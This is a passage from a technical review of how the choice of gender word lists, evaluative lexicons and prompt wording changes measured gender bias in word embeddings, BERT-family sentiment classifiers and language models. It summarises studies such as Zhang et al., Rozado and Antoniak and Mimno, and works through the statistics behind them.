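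Selvam and colleagues also varied the length of a word list, but it listed occupations rather than gender words. They drew 100 random samples at each of three sizes, 10, 25 and 50 per cent of the 164 occupations in BiasNLI, and recalculated the bias scores for each sample. Three of the five models had overlapping ranges of scores, so their order depended on which occupations a sample contained. The scores varied less as the samples grew.

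Some of that is simple arithmetic. If a score averages one value per word, and a tester draws *n* words at random from a list of *N*, the standard deviation of the score is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-n/N}{n}}$$

The score's spread across random lists of 82 of the 164 words is about a third of its spread across lists of 16, whatever the words are. Part of the reason is that two random halves of the list share many words. The contrast with the film reviews is still useful, because when each test sentence contains one word from the list, a longer random list makes the score steadier without raising it.

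### Newer classifiers and language models

A tester can't use a pronoun list in Bengali, because Bengali pronouns don't show gender. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, fine-tuned two BERT-family models on each of 19 Bengali sentiment datasets. They tested the resulting 38 classifiers with 25,396 pairs of sentences that mention gender directly, and with other sentences that imply it through first names and family words.

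Twenty-three of the classifiers (61 per cent) gave higher scores to male sentences and nine (24 per cent) to female ones. Das and colleagues combine the direct and implied mentions, so readers can't tell whether the two kinds of words give conflicting results. Bengali names and family words can also indicate whether a person is Hindu or Muslim, so swapping them without accounting for this could change religion along with gender.

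Bengali has two everyday words for water, one more common in Bangladesh and the other in India. In an example from Das and colleagues, a classifier scored the sentence "Water is an important element of the environment" .98 with one word and .11 with the other. They treat this as nationality bias, but it also matters for gender tests because it shows that swapping two words with the same meaning can move the score by most of the scale.

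*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (Hossain, Haque and colleagues, 2025) reports results for individual gender pairs. It measures how strongly a model links professions to gender, using the probabilities the model gives to missing words. For BERT base, the bias score was 1.27 with *he* and *she* but 2.51 with *his* and *her*, though a tester might treat the two pairs as interchangeable. Differences between the test sentences probably account for some of the gap, because *his* needs a different place in the sentence from *he*. The test measures word prediction, so a classifier built on the same model might behave differently.

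Testers of large language models must also choose how to word the prompt. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models to continue or complete texts about people with physical attributes such as long hair, and recorded the probabilities of *he*, *she* and *they*. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction. To compare two prompts, they added up the absolute differences in the three probabilities and halved the sum, which gives 0 for identical answers and 1 for completely different ones.

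The average was around .5 for most of the models, and mentioning gender generally had more effect than adding an instruction. Prompts that looked more like a gender test produced more *they* and less *he*. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in the prompts of two earlier bias tests, the measured bias shifted and sometimes reversed. They didn't compare gender lists, but their results suggest that lists could also matter by drawing more or less attention to gender. Describing someone as "a female patient" emphasizes gender more than just using *she*, and a model might respond to that emphasis as well as to the gender.

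In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with each of 200 statements expressing stereotypes. They worded each question five ways, all with the same meaning. For 17.1 per cent of the 1,600 pairs of model and statement, the five answers were not all the same.

Some of those changes would have happened without any rewording. On a smaller set of 320 combinations, answers varied in 10.5 per cent of cases across three wordings, and in 6.3 per cent when Gan and colleagues sent the same question three times. More than half of the variation across wordings was therefore not due to the wording. Changing the whole format of the task had a larger effect on comparisons between models. Across four formats, 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order.

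Gan and colleagues also compared ways of estimating a model's average over 360 prompts from 200 answers per model. The estimates were off by an average of 10.6 percentage points when they put all 200 statements into one prompt template, but by only 1.9 points when they drew the 200 answers at random from all the templates. A gender test could likewise spread its sentences over many word pairs, though the average would still depend on which pairs the tester considers suitable.

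None of these studies varies the gender word list with a large language model as the classifier. Young and Matthews come closest. They gave Gemini-3-Flash emergency cases, and it tended to rate women as less urgent only when the first name changed along with the stated gender. A test that changed only the stated gender would have missed this tendency, but first names carry associations besides gender, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word list.

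## Changing the gender words in word-embedding tests

Word embeddings provide the most direct evidence that gender words aren't interchangeable. A researcher can keep the embedding and the tested words fixed, replace *he* and *she* with *man* and *woman*, and recalculate the score. Coverage and the number of swaps can't affect the result, because the test doesn't alter any text. But this evidence is about word vectors rather than trained classifiers, so it may not apply to those used on film reviews.

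### What a single pair can do

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, identified two flaws in the WEAT. One concerns word frequency. They call a word such as *door* unbiased with respect to *man* and *woman* if it keeps company with both words to the same degree in the training text. In word2vec, a common type of embedding, and under idealized conditions, the vector for *door* then has the same inner product with both gender words. (The inner product is the top line of the cosine formula.) The WEAT also divides by the vectors' lengths, and these depend on how common each word is:

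$$\lVert\vec x\rVert^2\approx\alpha_1\log p(x)+\alpha_2$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the word's frequency, and the two alphas are constants. If *man* and *woman* differ in frequency, dividing by vector length turns equal inner products into unequal cosines. Suppose both inner products are 3 and the vectors for *door*, *man* and *woman* have lengths of 2, 3 and 2.5. The cosines are 3/(2 × 3) = .5 for *man* and 3/(2 × 2.5) = .6 for *woman*, so *door* appears to lean female even though it is unbiased by definition.

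Ethayarajh and colleagues say that this often goes unnoticed because most gender words are about as common as the words they are paired with. *Guy* is much more common than *gal*, yet Bolukbasi and colleagues included the two among the ten pairs they used to define gender.

The other flaw appears when a test compares only two words, such as *door* and *curtain*. If their association scores are *a* and *b*, the population standard deviation of the two scores is half the distance between them, so the effect size is

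$$d=\frac{a-b}{\lvert a-b\rvert/2}=\pm 2$$

This is the maximum, however small the difference between *a* and *b*. (With the sample standard deviation, the result is always ±1.41, which is the maximum for that version.) Using more gender words would change *a* and *b*, but it could only change the sign of the effect size. A tester who picks the gender words can therefore pick the answer, as these examples show:

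| Words compared | Gender words | Difference in association | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Door* and *curtain* | *Masculine*, *feminine* | .021 | *Door* is more male |
| *Door* and *curtain* | *Woman*, *man* | .071 | *Door* is more female |
| *Dog* and *cat* | *Masculine*, *feminine* | .063 | *Dog* is more male |
| *Dog* and *cat* | *Womanly*, *manly* | .001 | *Dog* is more female |
| *Bowtie* and *corsage* | *Masculine*, *feminine* | .017 | *Bowtie* is more male |
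| *Bowtie* and *corsage* | *Girly*, *masculine* | .054 | *Bowtie* is more female |

All six results have an effect size of 2 and a p-value of zero, which normally indicates overwhelming evidence. The p-value is the share of rearrangements of the tested words that give a larger difference. Two words can be arranged in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or .5. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also counts rearrangements that give an equal difference. By that rule, the lowest possible p-value would be .5, and none of these results could be significant.

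Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the gender words to produce contradictions, and few testers would pair *girly* with *masculine*. The examples prove that the gender words can decide the direction of a result, but not that they often do. Still, *woman* and *man* are an obvious choice for any gender list, and *masculine* and *feminine* are not an unusual one.

### Ten pairs and 320 professions

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, measured how often ordinary gender pairs disagree. They took 320 professions and ten gender pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues, and used a word2vec embedding that had learned from Google News. The pairs were *she*/*he*, *her*/*his*, *herself*/*himself*, *woman*/*man*, *girl*/*boy*, *daughter*/*son*, *mother*/*father*, *gal*/*guy*, *female*/*male* and *Mary*/*John*. For each profession and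 pair, they calculated a bias score in three ways:

- The cosine difference is the profession's similarity to one gender word minus its similarity to the other. This is the WEAT's association score with a single word on each side.
- The relational inner product association (RIPA), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed as a replacement for the WEAT, avoids dividing by the length of each gender word's vector. For a profession *w* and a pair *x* and *y*, it is $\vec w\cdot(\vec x-\vec y)/\lVert\vec x-\vec y\rVert$.
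- The neighbourhood measure takes the profession's 100 nearest words and compares how many lean female with how many lean male.

The sign of each score says whether the profession leans male or female. To compare the pairs, Zhang and colleagues treated each one as a judge who labels all 320 professions, and calculated how well the judges agreed using a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

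*P*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *P*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the judges call half the professions male, chance agreement is 50 per cent, and a kappa of .45 means two judges agree on 72.5 per cent of professions.

| Scoring method | Agreement on direction (kappa) | Changes of pair that moved the score by over one standard deviation |
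|---|---|---|
| Cosine difference | .45 | 69% |
| RIPA | .42 | 66% |
| Neighbourhood measure | .29 | 71% |

All ten word pairs gave the same direction of bias for only about a quarter of the professions with the first two methods, and for fewer than 15 per cent with the neighbourhood measure. With RIPA, *surgeon* comes out as male when the pair is *she* and *he* but female when it is *woman* and *man*.

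A score near zero can change sign after a tiny shift, so kappa alone doesn't show that the disagreements are large. The last column suggests that many are. Its standard deviation comes from the scores of 48,088 common words with all ten pairs. Those scores roughly follow a normal distribution, so two picked at random would differ by more than one standard deviation about 48 per cent of the time. The professions exceed this rate, either because their scores vary more than those of ordinary words or because some pairs shift most professions in the same direction. One standard deviation is therefore a fairly low threshold for professions, but changing the pair clearly changes the scores by more than a small amount.

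The choice of gender pair matters much more than the choice between two scoring formulas, the cosine difference and RIPA. Ethayarajh and colleagues had argued that RIPA is robust to the choice of pair, and that using *king* and *queen* instead of *man* and *woman* would make a negligible difference. When Zhang and colleagues made this substitution, the measured bias changed direction for 91 of the 320 professions (28 per cent). With the pair held fixed, the two formulas agreed on direction with an average kappa of .83.

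Geometry explains much of the disagreement. Subtracting one gender word's vector from its partner's gives a direction for gender. The directions from the ten pairs have an average cosine of .5, or an angle of 60 degrees. This is very close for word embeddings, where the directions from random pairs of words have an average cosine of zero. But two directions 60 degrees apart assign the same sign to a randomly oriented vector only two-thirds of the time (1 − 60/180). That would give a kappa of .33, not far below the observed values for the first two methods. The ten directions share a gender component, but much of each is specific to its pair of words.

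Some of that has nothing to do with gender. When Zhang and colleagues capitalized *she* and *he*, the kappa for agreement in direction between the old and new cosine differences was only .65. For *gal* and *guy*, it was .03, which is close to chance, perhaps because *Gal* and *Guy* are also first names.

These quirks are mostly repeatable. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained each of their embeddings 32 times from different random starting points and scored words with 23 gender pairs. Most pairs and most tested words gave consistent scores across the 32 versions, so the disagreement between pairs is unlikely to be just an accident of one training run. A tester who always uses the same pair will therefore get a stable score, and may mistake that stability for evidence that the pair represents gender well.

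Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak likewise found that individual words within a list varied a lot. Gender words showed clearer associations than the other groups they studied, but in an embedding trained on Reddit posts, a few gender words were slightly closer to the stereotypes of the opposite sex.

### No pair is best for everything

If one gender pair were simply better than the rest, testers could use it and ignore the others. Zhang and colleagues looked for such a pair using words whose expected gender is known. One set had 26 animal names, such as *lioness* and *rooster*. The other had 58 words for traits that a well-known psychological questionnaire from the 1970s treats as desirable in women or in men, such as *compassionate* and *assertive*. These are the kappas between the expected gender and the sign of the cosine difference for six of the ten pairs:

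| Gender pair | Animal names | Stereotyped traits |
|---|---|---|
| *She*, *he* | .54 | .35 |
| *Woman*, *man* | .54 | .07 |
| *Girl*, *boy* | .54 | −.08 |
| *Gal*, *guy* | .46 | .39 |
| *Mother*, *father* | .23 | .45 |
| *Female*, *male* | .08 | .01 |

*Mother* and *father* did best on the traits, where *woman* and *man* were little better than guessing. On the animals, *woman* and *man* were among the best and *mother* and *father* among the worst. The animal set has only 26 answers, so a kappa of .54 means 20 correct and .23 means 16. Small differences in that column mean little, but the reversal between columns suggests that the right gender word depends on the kind of bias being tested for. A family word may pick up stereotypes about warmth and care that *man* and *woman* miss.

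The poor results for *female* and *male* are surprising, since these words name the two categories directly. Sedoc and Ungar (2019), in *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification*, also found that they work badly. They studied ELMo and BERT, which give a word a different vector depending on the sentence it appears in. When they plotted the vectors of *man* and *woman* along the main directions in the vectors of *male* and *female*, the two groups overlapped. They separated well along the directions from *John* and *Mary*. Sedoc and Ungar suggest that people mostly use *male* and *female* for animals or for exceptions, as in "the male model". That explanation doesn't fit well with the animal results in the table, where *female* and *male* did worst of the six pairs.

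### Lists from published papers

Researchers usually combine several gender words, which should average out some quirks of single pairs. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) tested whole sets of words from earlier studies. They imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviewers write about women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained one group of embeddings on 197,000 reviews of romance novels and another on 136,000 reviews of history books and biographies. They then measured how close six published sets of female words were to the unpleasant words in Caliskan and colleagues' test.

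The six sets gave similar results for romance but very different results for history and biography. Some sets made the two genres look alike and others made them look far apart, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which paper the words came from. Some of the sets are mainly everyday words such as *woman*, *she* and *daughter*. Another includes *empress*, *queen* and *witch*, which probably appear near words for war and execution in reviews of history books, whatever the reviewers think of women. How much the choice of gender words matters can therefore vary greatly from one collection of texts to another.

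This comparison probably overstates the problem for an ordinary gender test. One of the six sets contains only jobs stereotyped as female, such as *nanny* and *receptionist*, and no gender words. The measurement also leaves out male words. If history reviews mention unpleasant things more often in general, male words might be just as close to unpleasant words, and a WEAT would subtract that shared closeness.

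Antoniak and Mimno also measured how well a set of male words separates from a set of female words. They used the two sets to find a gender direction in an embedding trained on Wikipedia articles, then ranked the whole vocabulary along it. Their coherence score is the distance between the average ranks of the male and female words, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Caliskan and colleagues' family words, which include pronouns, scored .909. A much longer list by Zhao and colleagues scored .375. It contains common words such as *mothers* and *fathers*, but also *countrywoman*, *maidservant* and *sororal* (the female counterpart of *fraternal*), and pairs *menopause* with *andropause*.

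A longer list can therefore represent gender less clearly than eight well-chosen pairs. The comparison doesn't show whether length itself is a cause, because the words in the lists also differ in how common they are and how many other meanings they have.

### Shuffled pairs

The way a list pairs its words can matter too. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction by taking the differences between paired words and using principal component analysis to find the one direction that accounts for most of their variation. Antoniak and Mimno repeated this with the same ten pairs in embeddings trained on *New York Times* articles. They then shuffled the pairs, so that *herself* went with *man*, for example, and *daughter* with *he*.

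With the original pairs, one direction clearly dominated. Its words included *herself*, *she* and *pregnant* at one end and *his*, *himself* and *baseball* at the other. After shuffling, no single direction dominated, and the words at the ends were mixed, with *mother* and *aunt* at the same end as *father* and *son*. This is probably because *herself* and *himself* differ in little except gender, while *herself* and *man* also differ in grammar and use, which makes the gender difference harder to isolate.

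Shuffling the pairs doesn't always weaken the result. For words about social class, such as *richest* and *poorest*, the shuffled pairs produced a stronger main direction than the intended ones, and for some sets of names the order made no noticeable difference. Shuffling doesn't affect the WEAT, which averages over each set regardless of how the words are paired. Like the principal-component method, a counterfactual swap depends on the pairing, because it replaces each word with its partner. Jentzsch and Turan's difficulties in finding partners for *guy* and *lady* therefore affect the measurement, but they wouldn't show up in a WEAT with the same words.

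### Names and nouns give different tests

First names are a common alternative to gender nouns, but they also carry information about age, class and ethnicity. May and colleagues adapted the WEAT to sentence encoders, programs that turn a sentence into a vector. They put each word into simple sentences such as "This is Katie" and compared the sentence vectors. For several of Caliskan and colleagues' tests, they also made a second version that replaced names with general terms for the group, or the reverse. Across the seven encoders and the biases they tested, which included race as well as gender, significant associations were more common with names than with group terms.

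That could mean that names are more sensitive to real stereotypes, or that they bring in associations unrelated to gender. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that switching from *man* and *woman* to *John* and *Amy* changes the test, even if a paper describes both versions as tests of gender. The paper's main table contains only the results for names, which show bias more often.

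Mixing the two kinds of word can cause another problem. Sedoc and Ungar found that *man* and *woman* separate cleanly along the main direction in their ELMo vectors. When they added *Mary* and *John*, the main direction separated names from nouns instead. When they added *boy* and *girl*, it separated adults from children, so a researcher who took that direction to be gender would be measuring age. Sedoc and Ungar judged these results from plots and report no numbers for the separation, but the plots for BERT and ELMo show similar results. They recommend analysing pronouns, nouns and names separately and then combining the results.

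### How far this applies to classifiers

These results make it likely that a classifier will react differently to different gender words. For a very simple classifier, the connection is exact. Suppose it averages the vectors of the *n* words in a review and takes the inner product with a list of learned weights, $\vec\theta$. Replacing one male word *x* with its female partner *y* changes the raw output by

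$$\frac{\vec\theta\cdot(\vec y-\vec x)}{n}$$

Apart from the scaling, this is the same calculation as RIPA, with the classifier's weights in place of *surgeon*. Such a classifier could favour men when a tester swaps *he* and *she* but women when the tester swaps *man* and *woman*. BERT-family classifiers are much more complicated, because each word's vector depends on its context and fine-tuning changes the whole network. BERT large's reversal between the shorter lists and the full list is the kind of result we would expect from the simple case, but the embedding studies don't establish its cause.

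The evidence about rare words transfers less well to text classifiers. The WEAT weights every word on a list equally, so *countrywoman* has as much influence as *she*. In a counterfactual swap, a word's influence depends on how often it occurs in the text, so rare words that spoil an embedding test may barely change a film-review score.

The size of an embedding's bias is also a poor guide to the size of a classifier's, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found. They altered the bias in each embedding either by changing its training text or by adjusting the finished vectors. They then compared the WEAT scores with the applications' gender gaps in precision (the share of positive answers that were right) and in recall (the share of true cases found):

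| Application | Relation between WEAT score and gender gap |
|---|---|
| English coreference, word2vec | Moderate positive correlation |
| English coreference, fastText | No significant correlation |
| English hate speech | None overall. For recall, positive when they adjusted the vectors and negative when they changed the text |
| Spanish hate speech | No positive correlation, and a moderate negative one for precision with fastText |

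The relationship was clearest between the coreference test and the WEAT, which had the most in common because both use words for careers. The type of embedding could also reverse the application's bias. Before any adjustment, precision on English hate speech with fastText was 10 points higher for messages aimed at men, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower for those messages.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used only one set of gender words for each WEAT test, and scores from another set might have predicted the gaps better. They also replaced the first names in the career test with general gender words, because the coreference data contains no names. They call this a small substitution, but May and colleagues' results suggest that it could have changed the scores.

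The evidence for BERT-family models is more limited. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned five models to predict people's occupations from their biographies. Four of them, DistilBERT, RoBERTa base and both sizes of BERT, also appear in the film-review experiment. Some bias scores from the pretrained models correlated strongly with the fine-tuned classifiers' gender gaps, and others much less. With only five models, a correlation must exceed about .88 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so it is hard to tell which scores are useful.

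The sentence template and the choice of vector can also make these scores inconsistent. Delobelle and colleagues compared bias scores from "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words. When they used one vector for the whole sentence, as May and colleagues do for BERT, the two sets of scores had a slight negative correlation. The scores were more consistent when they used only the vector of the inserted word. Delobelle and colleagues recommend avoiding embedding-based scores where possible and testing the finished classifier.

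## Changing the positive and negative words

The WEAT needs a list of positive and negative words as well as a gender list, and a tester can change that list without changing the gender words. In *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, Rozado (2020) compared 17 such lists in seven embeddings pretrained on news, Wikipedia, tweets and general web text.

The main list was the Harvard General Inquirer lexicon, which has 3,623 words with hand-assigned positive or negative labels. A word with several meanings got the label of its most common meaning, so *fun* counts as positive despite its unkind sense in "make fun of". The other 16 lists included general sentiment lexicons, lists of character traits and the WEAT's 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words.

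### Positive words along a gender axis

Rozado measured associations with a gender axis, which is a direction in the embedding that runs from male words to female words. To build one, he added up the vectors of male words such as *man* and *men* and scaled the sum to length 1. He did the same for the female words. If $\hat m$ and $\hat f$ are the two results, the axis is

$$\hat g=\frac{\hat f-\hat m}{\lVert\hat f-\hat m\rVert}$$

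A word's position on the axis is the inner product of its vector with $\hat g$, and a higher number means the word is closer to the female end. This is nearly the same as the WEAT's association score, because both compare the word's similarity to the female words with its similarity to the male words.

Rozado then calculated the correlation between the words' positions and their labels, +1 for positive words and −1 for negative ones. He used Spearman's correlation, which replaces the positions with their ranks so that extreme words have less influence. A result above zero means that positive words tend to be closer to the female end than negative ones do. In a lexicon with equal numbers of positive and negative words, a correlation of .1 means that a random positive word is closer to the female end than a random negative word about 56 per cent of the time.

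Positive words were slightly closer to the female end in most of the embeddings and with most of the gender axes. The association was close to zero in five of the seven embeddings when first names defined the axis, and the Twitter embedding showed no apparent gender bias overall.

The WEAT's 50 words showed no association with the axis from *man* to *woman*, whereas in the other lexicons, positive words were often associated with the female end. Rozado attributes this difference to the list's small size, which is plausible because a short list can easily miss a mild association. With 50 words, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about .14 in either direction, compared with less than .02 for 3,623 words.

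But the result also depends on the gender words. In the preprint of the same study, Rozado (2019) gives the WEAT list's correlations for five gender axes:

| Words that define the axis | Lowest of seven embeddings | Highest of seven embeddings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Man*, *men* and *woman*, *women*, with similar words | −.30 | .22 | .02 |
| *Father*, *son* and *mother*, *daughter*, with similar words | −.05 | .35 | .14 |
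| *Boy*, *boys* and *girl*, *girls* | −.14 | .41 | .14 |
| 200 male and 200 female names | −.15 | .61 | .18 |
| *Masculine*, *masculinity* and *feminine*, *femininity* | .41 | .61 | .52 |

The same 50 words that showed no association with *man* and *woman* were strongly associated with *masculine* and *feminine* in every embedding. A short evaluative list can therefore detect a large association, and a result of "no bias" applies only to the combination of lists tested.

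In the other four rows, the direction depends on the embedding. *Are We Consistently Biased?* also found large differences between embeddings with both lists fixed. The effect size for mathematics, arts and gender was 1.2 in a GloVe embedding trained on Wikipedia, but −0.2 and not statistically significant in one trained on tweets.

### What the lexicons agree on

The 17 lexicons gave similar results overall, with an average correlation of .84. This figure apparently covers all the axes in the study, including those for race, age, wealth, looks, religion and politics, so it can be high even if the lexicons give different results for gender. For example, if one lexicon gives associations of .8, .7, .3 and .1 on four axes and another gives .8, .7, .3 and −.1, their results have a correlation of .99 even though the associations on the last axis are in opposite directions.

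The real results have a similar spread. With the WEAT list, the average association was .81 for beauty and .69 for wealth, far above the .02 for *man* and *woman*. Any reasonable list will link pleasant words to beauty and wealth. The choice of list matters more when the association is weak, as it often was for gender.

A long word list can also miss a bias that other lists detect. The Harvard lexicon showed no substantial bias against common nouns that refer to African Americans, while many of the other lexicons showed a slight but consistent one. Rozado therefore recommends using several large lexicons.

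Lexicons also give the same label to words that are good or bad in different ways. Rozado points out that many lexicons label both *sufferer* and *uncompassionate* as negative, though *sufferer* invites sympathy and *uncompassionate* criticizes someone's character. If a group's words are close to negative words, the overall correlation doesn't show which kind is responsible.

Rozado concludes that concern about bias against women in embeddings is perhaps overstated. Of the 26 papers on gender bias that he found, 19 described bias against women and none considered bias against men. He also notes that male words are closer than female words to *janitor*, *beggar* and *murderer*, as well as to *programmer* and *engineer*. His results are good evidence that these embeddings don't generally link women with unpleasant words. But they don't rule out harmful bias about work, because an embedding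 can place both female words near *kind* and male words near *engineer*.

### Why averaging gives stable results

Rozado also tested how much the results depend on individual words in the gender word lists that define an axis. He removed a random 25, 50 or 75 per cent of these words, rebuilt the axis and repeated the measurement, 500 times for each percentage. He kept the evaluative words fixed.

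Removing a quarter of the words made almost no difference. Removing half or three-quarters often weakened the associations but rarely reversed them, and the results for the long lists of names were especially stable. However, Rozado reports averages over the 500 repetitions and the seven embeddings, so the associations could have reversed in some repetitions without changing the direction of the average.

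Some stability is what we would expect from the geometry. Suppose each gender pair gives a direction of length 1, and any two of these directions have a cosine of ρ. If a tester adds up *n* directions from one list and *n* from another, the inner product of the two sums is *n*²ρ, and each sum has a squared length of *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ. The cosine between the two combined directions is therefore

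$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine of .5 between the directions from their ten gender pairs. With that value, longer lists quickly become more alike:

| Pairs in each list | Angle between the two gender directions | Randomly oriented words that change sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60° | 33% |
| 5 | 34° | 19% |
| 10 | 25° | 14% |
| 20 | 18° | 10% |

Removing words is a milder test than using a new list, because the remaining words were all on the original list. Under the same assumptions, removing 5 of 20 pairs turns the direction by about 7 degrees, and removing 15 turns it by about 21 degrees.

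This is compatible with the reversals that Zhang and colleagues found with single pairs, because averaging can't reduce the quirks of a single pair. It is also compatible with reversals between lists of different kinds, because averaging reduces the features that vary from pair to pair but keeps those that all the pairs share. If people write differently about mothers and fathers, or aunts and uncles, in ways that reflect family roles, a longer list of family words will keep that difference. Removing some of the words won't reveal the problem, because the remaining words have it too.

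A long list of positive and negative character traits gives a stable measure of how an embedding links gender to character, but that measure may not agree with one based on an equally long list of pleasant and unpleasant events.

*Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022) reviews measurements on two-ended axes like Rozado's and concludes that embeddings give valid and reliable estimates of bias. Rozado's removal test supports the reliability claim for lists of similar words. Validity is harder to establish, because a list can produce the same result every time and still represent only one aspect of gender or sentiment.

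### The WEAT with dictionary categories

Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, replaced some of the WEAT's short lists with larger categories from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary that psychologists use to sort words by topic and emotion. They averaged the vectors in each LIWC category and measured how close each of the WEAT's other words was to that average. Their embedding, a version of GloVe trained on Wikipedia and news reports, appears to be one of the seven that Rozado used.

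| What the test compares | Words kept from the WEAT | New LIWC categories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sentiment | European-American and African-American names | Positive and negative emotion | European-American names still more positive |
| Gender and career | Male and female names | Work and family | Male names still closer to work, female names to family |
| Gender and school subjects | Mathematics, science and arts words | *He* and *she* categories | Mathematics and science still closer to male words, arts to female words |

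All three findings held. The first two tests changed the evaluative list and the third changed the gender list. Sutton and colleagues graph these results without giving effect sizes, so readers can see that the direction stayed the same but can't calculate how much the strength changed.

The career result became much weaker when a far larger set of names from a baby-name website replaced the WEAT's names, with only minor differences remaining between male and female names. The evaluative list was the same in both versions, so the names must have caused the change. Long lists of baby names probably include many rare names, names used for both sexes and names that are also ordinary words, all of which would weaken the measured difference.

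The choice of names also affected how well a correction seemed to work. Sutton and colleagues removed the direction between *himself* and *herself* from the embedding. This narrowed the work and family gap by 37.5 per cent with the original names and by 66 per cent with the larger set.

They also compared male and female names with positive and negative emotion words, a test that was not in the original WEAT. In the original set of names, the male ones were slightly more positive. For the larger set, they report no clear difference in one place and slightly more positive male names in another. This seems to conflict with Rozado's finding that positive words are closer to female ones, but his results for names were mostly near zero. In the Wikipedia and news embedding, his preprint gives a correlation of −.15 between the WEAT's 50 words and the names axis. This also links male names with positive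 words, though a correlation that small could easily be due to chance.

Lists of occupations have an advantage over lists of pleasant and unpleasant words because testers can compare them with employment statistics. Sutton and colleagues found a correlation of .57 between the gender associations of 62 occupations and the share of men in those jobs in the UK. Even so, *secretary* was among the occupations most associated with men, perhaps because news reports often mention secretaries of state. For pleasant and unpleasant words, testers have to rely on human judgments of what is pleasant.

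### Star ratings in place of a word list

Sentiment classifiers also rely on human judgments, but these come from the star ratings in the training data, so Jentzsch and Turan needed no list of positive and negative words.

The simple classifier described earlier, which averages word vectors, shows how the ratings replace the list. Take a male word *x* and a female word *y*, and let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the average vectors of the pleasant and unpleasant words. If all the word vectors have length 1, the two calculations are

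$$\text{WEAT difference}=(\vec x-\vec y)\cdot(\bar a-\bar b)$$

$$\text{Classifier difference}=\frac{(\vec x-\vec y)\cdot\vec\theta}{n}$$

In the classifier, the learned weights $\vec\theta$ take the place of $\bar a-\bar b$, the direction that the tester determines in the WEAT by choosing words. Training determines $\vec\theta$ from the reviews and their ratings.

This prevents the tester from influencing the result, even accidentally, by choosing which words count as pleasant or unpleasant. It also lets the classifier take context into account, so *fun* doesn't need one fixed label. And if a company uses the classifier to recommend films, its score is what affects those films.

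However, the ratings apply to films, not to people. An enthusiastic review of a thriller may be full of words like *murderer* and *victim*, which a sentiment lexicon would list as negative. A higher score for the male version therefore means that it looks more like a review of a film people enjoyed, not necessarily that the classifier links men with good qualities.

The classifier also learned from only two labels, so a seven-star review counted the same as a ten-star one. Its score is closer to an estimate of a review's label than to a measure of how much the reviewer liked the film. We therefore can't convert a difference of .0172 into a fraction of a star.

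A word list is also easier to examine than a BERT-family classifier. Anyone can read the WEAT's 50 words and object to one of them, but the corresponding information in the classifier is spread over millions of parameters.

In the film-review experiment, Jentzsch and Turan trained all the classifiers on the same star ratings, so their results don't show how much the measured bias depends on those ratings. The ratings could matter even if most of the bias comes from pretraining, as Jentzsch and Turan conclude. For example, if a pretrained model links *she* with romance and *he* with war, the finished classifier could favour women or men depending on whether the reviewers preferred romances or war films.

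Other tests suggest that the labels can affect the direction of the measured bias. Most of the systems that Kiritchenko and Mohammad found to favour one gender scored sentences about female people higher for joy but sentences about male people higher for fear. Das and colleagues' Bengali classifiers, trained on different datasets, also differed in which gender they favoured. Neither study isolates the effect of the labels, because the training texts differed as well.

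The labels may also help explain why most of the film-review classifiers favoured male versions while Rozado's embeddings mostly linked positive words with women, although the models and procedures differ too. A tester could check this by fine-tuning the same pretrained model several times on one set of reviews, using a different rating each time, such as one for the acting and one for the plot. Scoring the same male and female versions with each classifier would show how much the measured bias depends on which quality is rated.

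## What significance tests leave out, and how to test a list

BERT large appeared to favour women with two of Jentzsch and Turan's lists and men with the third, and all three results passed the strictest threshold of their significance test. The calculation is sound, but the test only checks whether a result could be due to chance in which reviews are in the collection. It takes the gender words as given, so it can't show whether other gender words would give the same result.

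### What the usual tests check

Jentzsch and Turan used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which suits paired scores that don't follow a normal distribution. The test drops reviews whose two versions have the same score and ranks the rest by the absolute difference between their scores. It then adds up the ranks for reviews where the male version scored higher, and does the same for those where the female version did. If gender had no systematic effect on the scores, the two totals would be about equal. A larger gap between them gives a lower p-value.

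With thousands of reviews, even a very slight imbalance can be statistically significant. With the pronoun list, DistilBERT's score changed in 16,301 reviews. For that many, the totals need to split only about 52 to 48 per cent to reach the strictest threshold (p < .001), even after a Bonferroni correction divides it by 63, the number of results. Jentzsch and Turan acknowledge that the large number of reviews probably contributes to the high significance, which does not necessarily mean a large effect.

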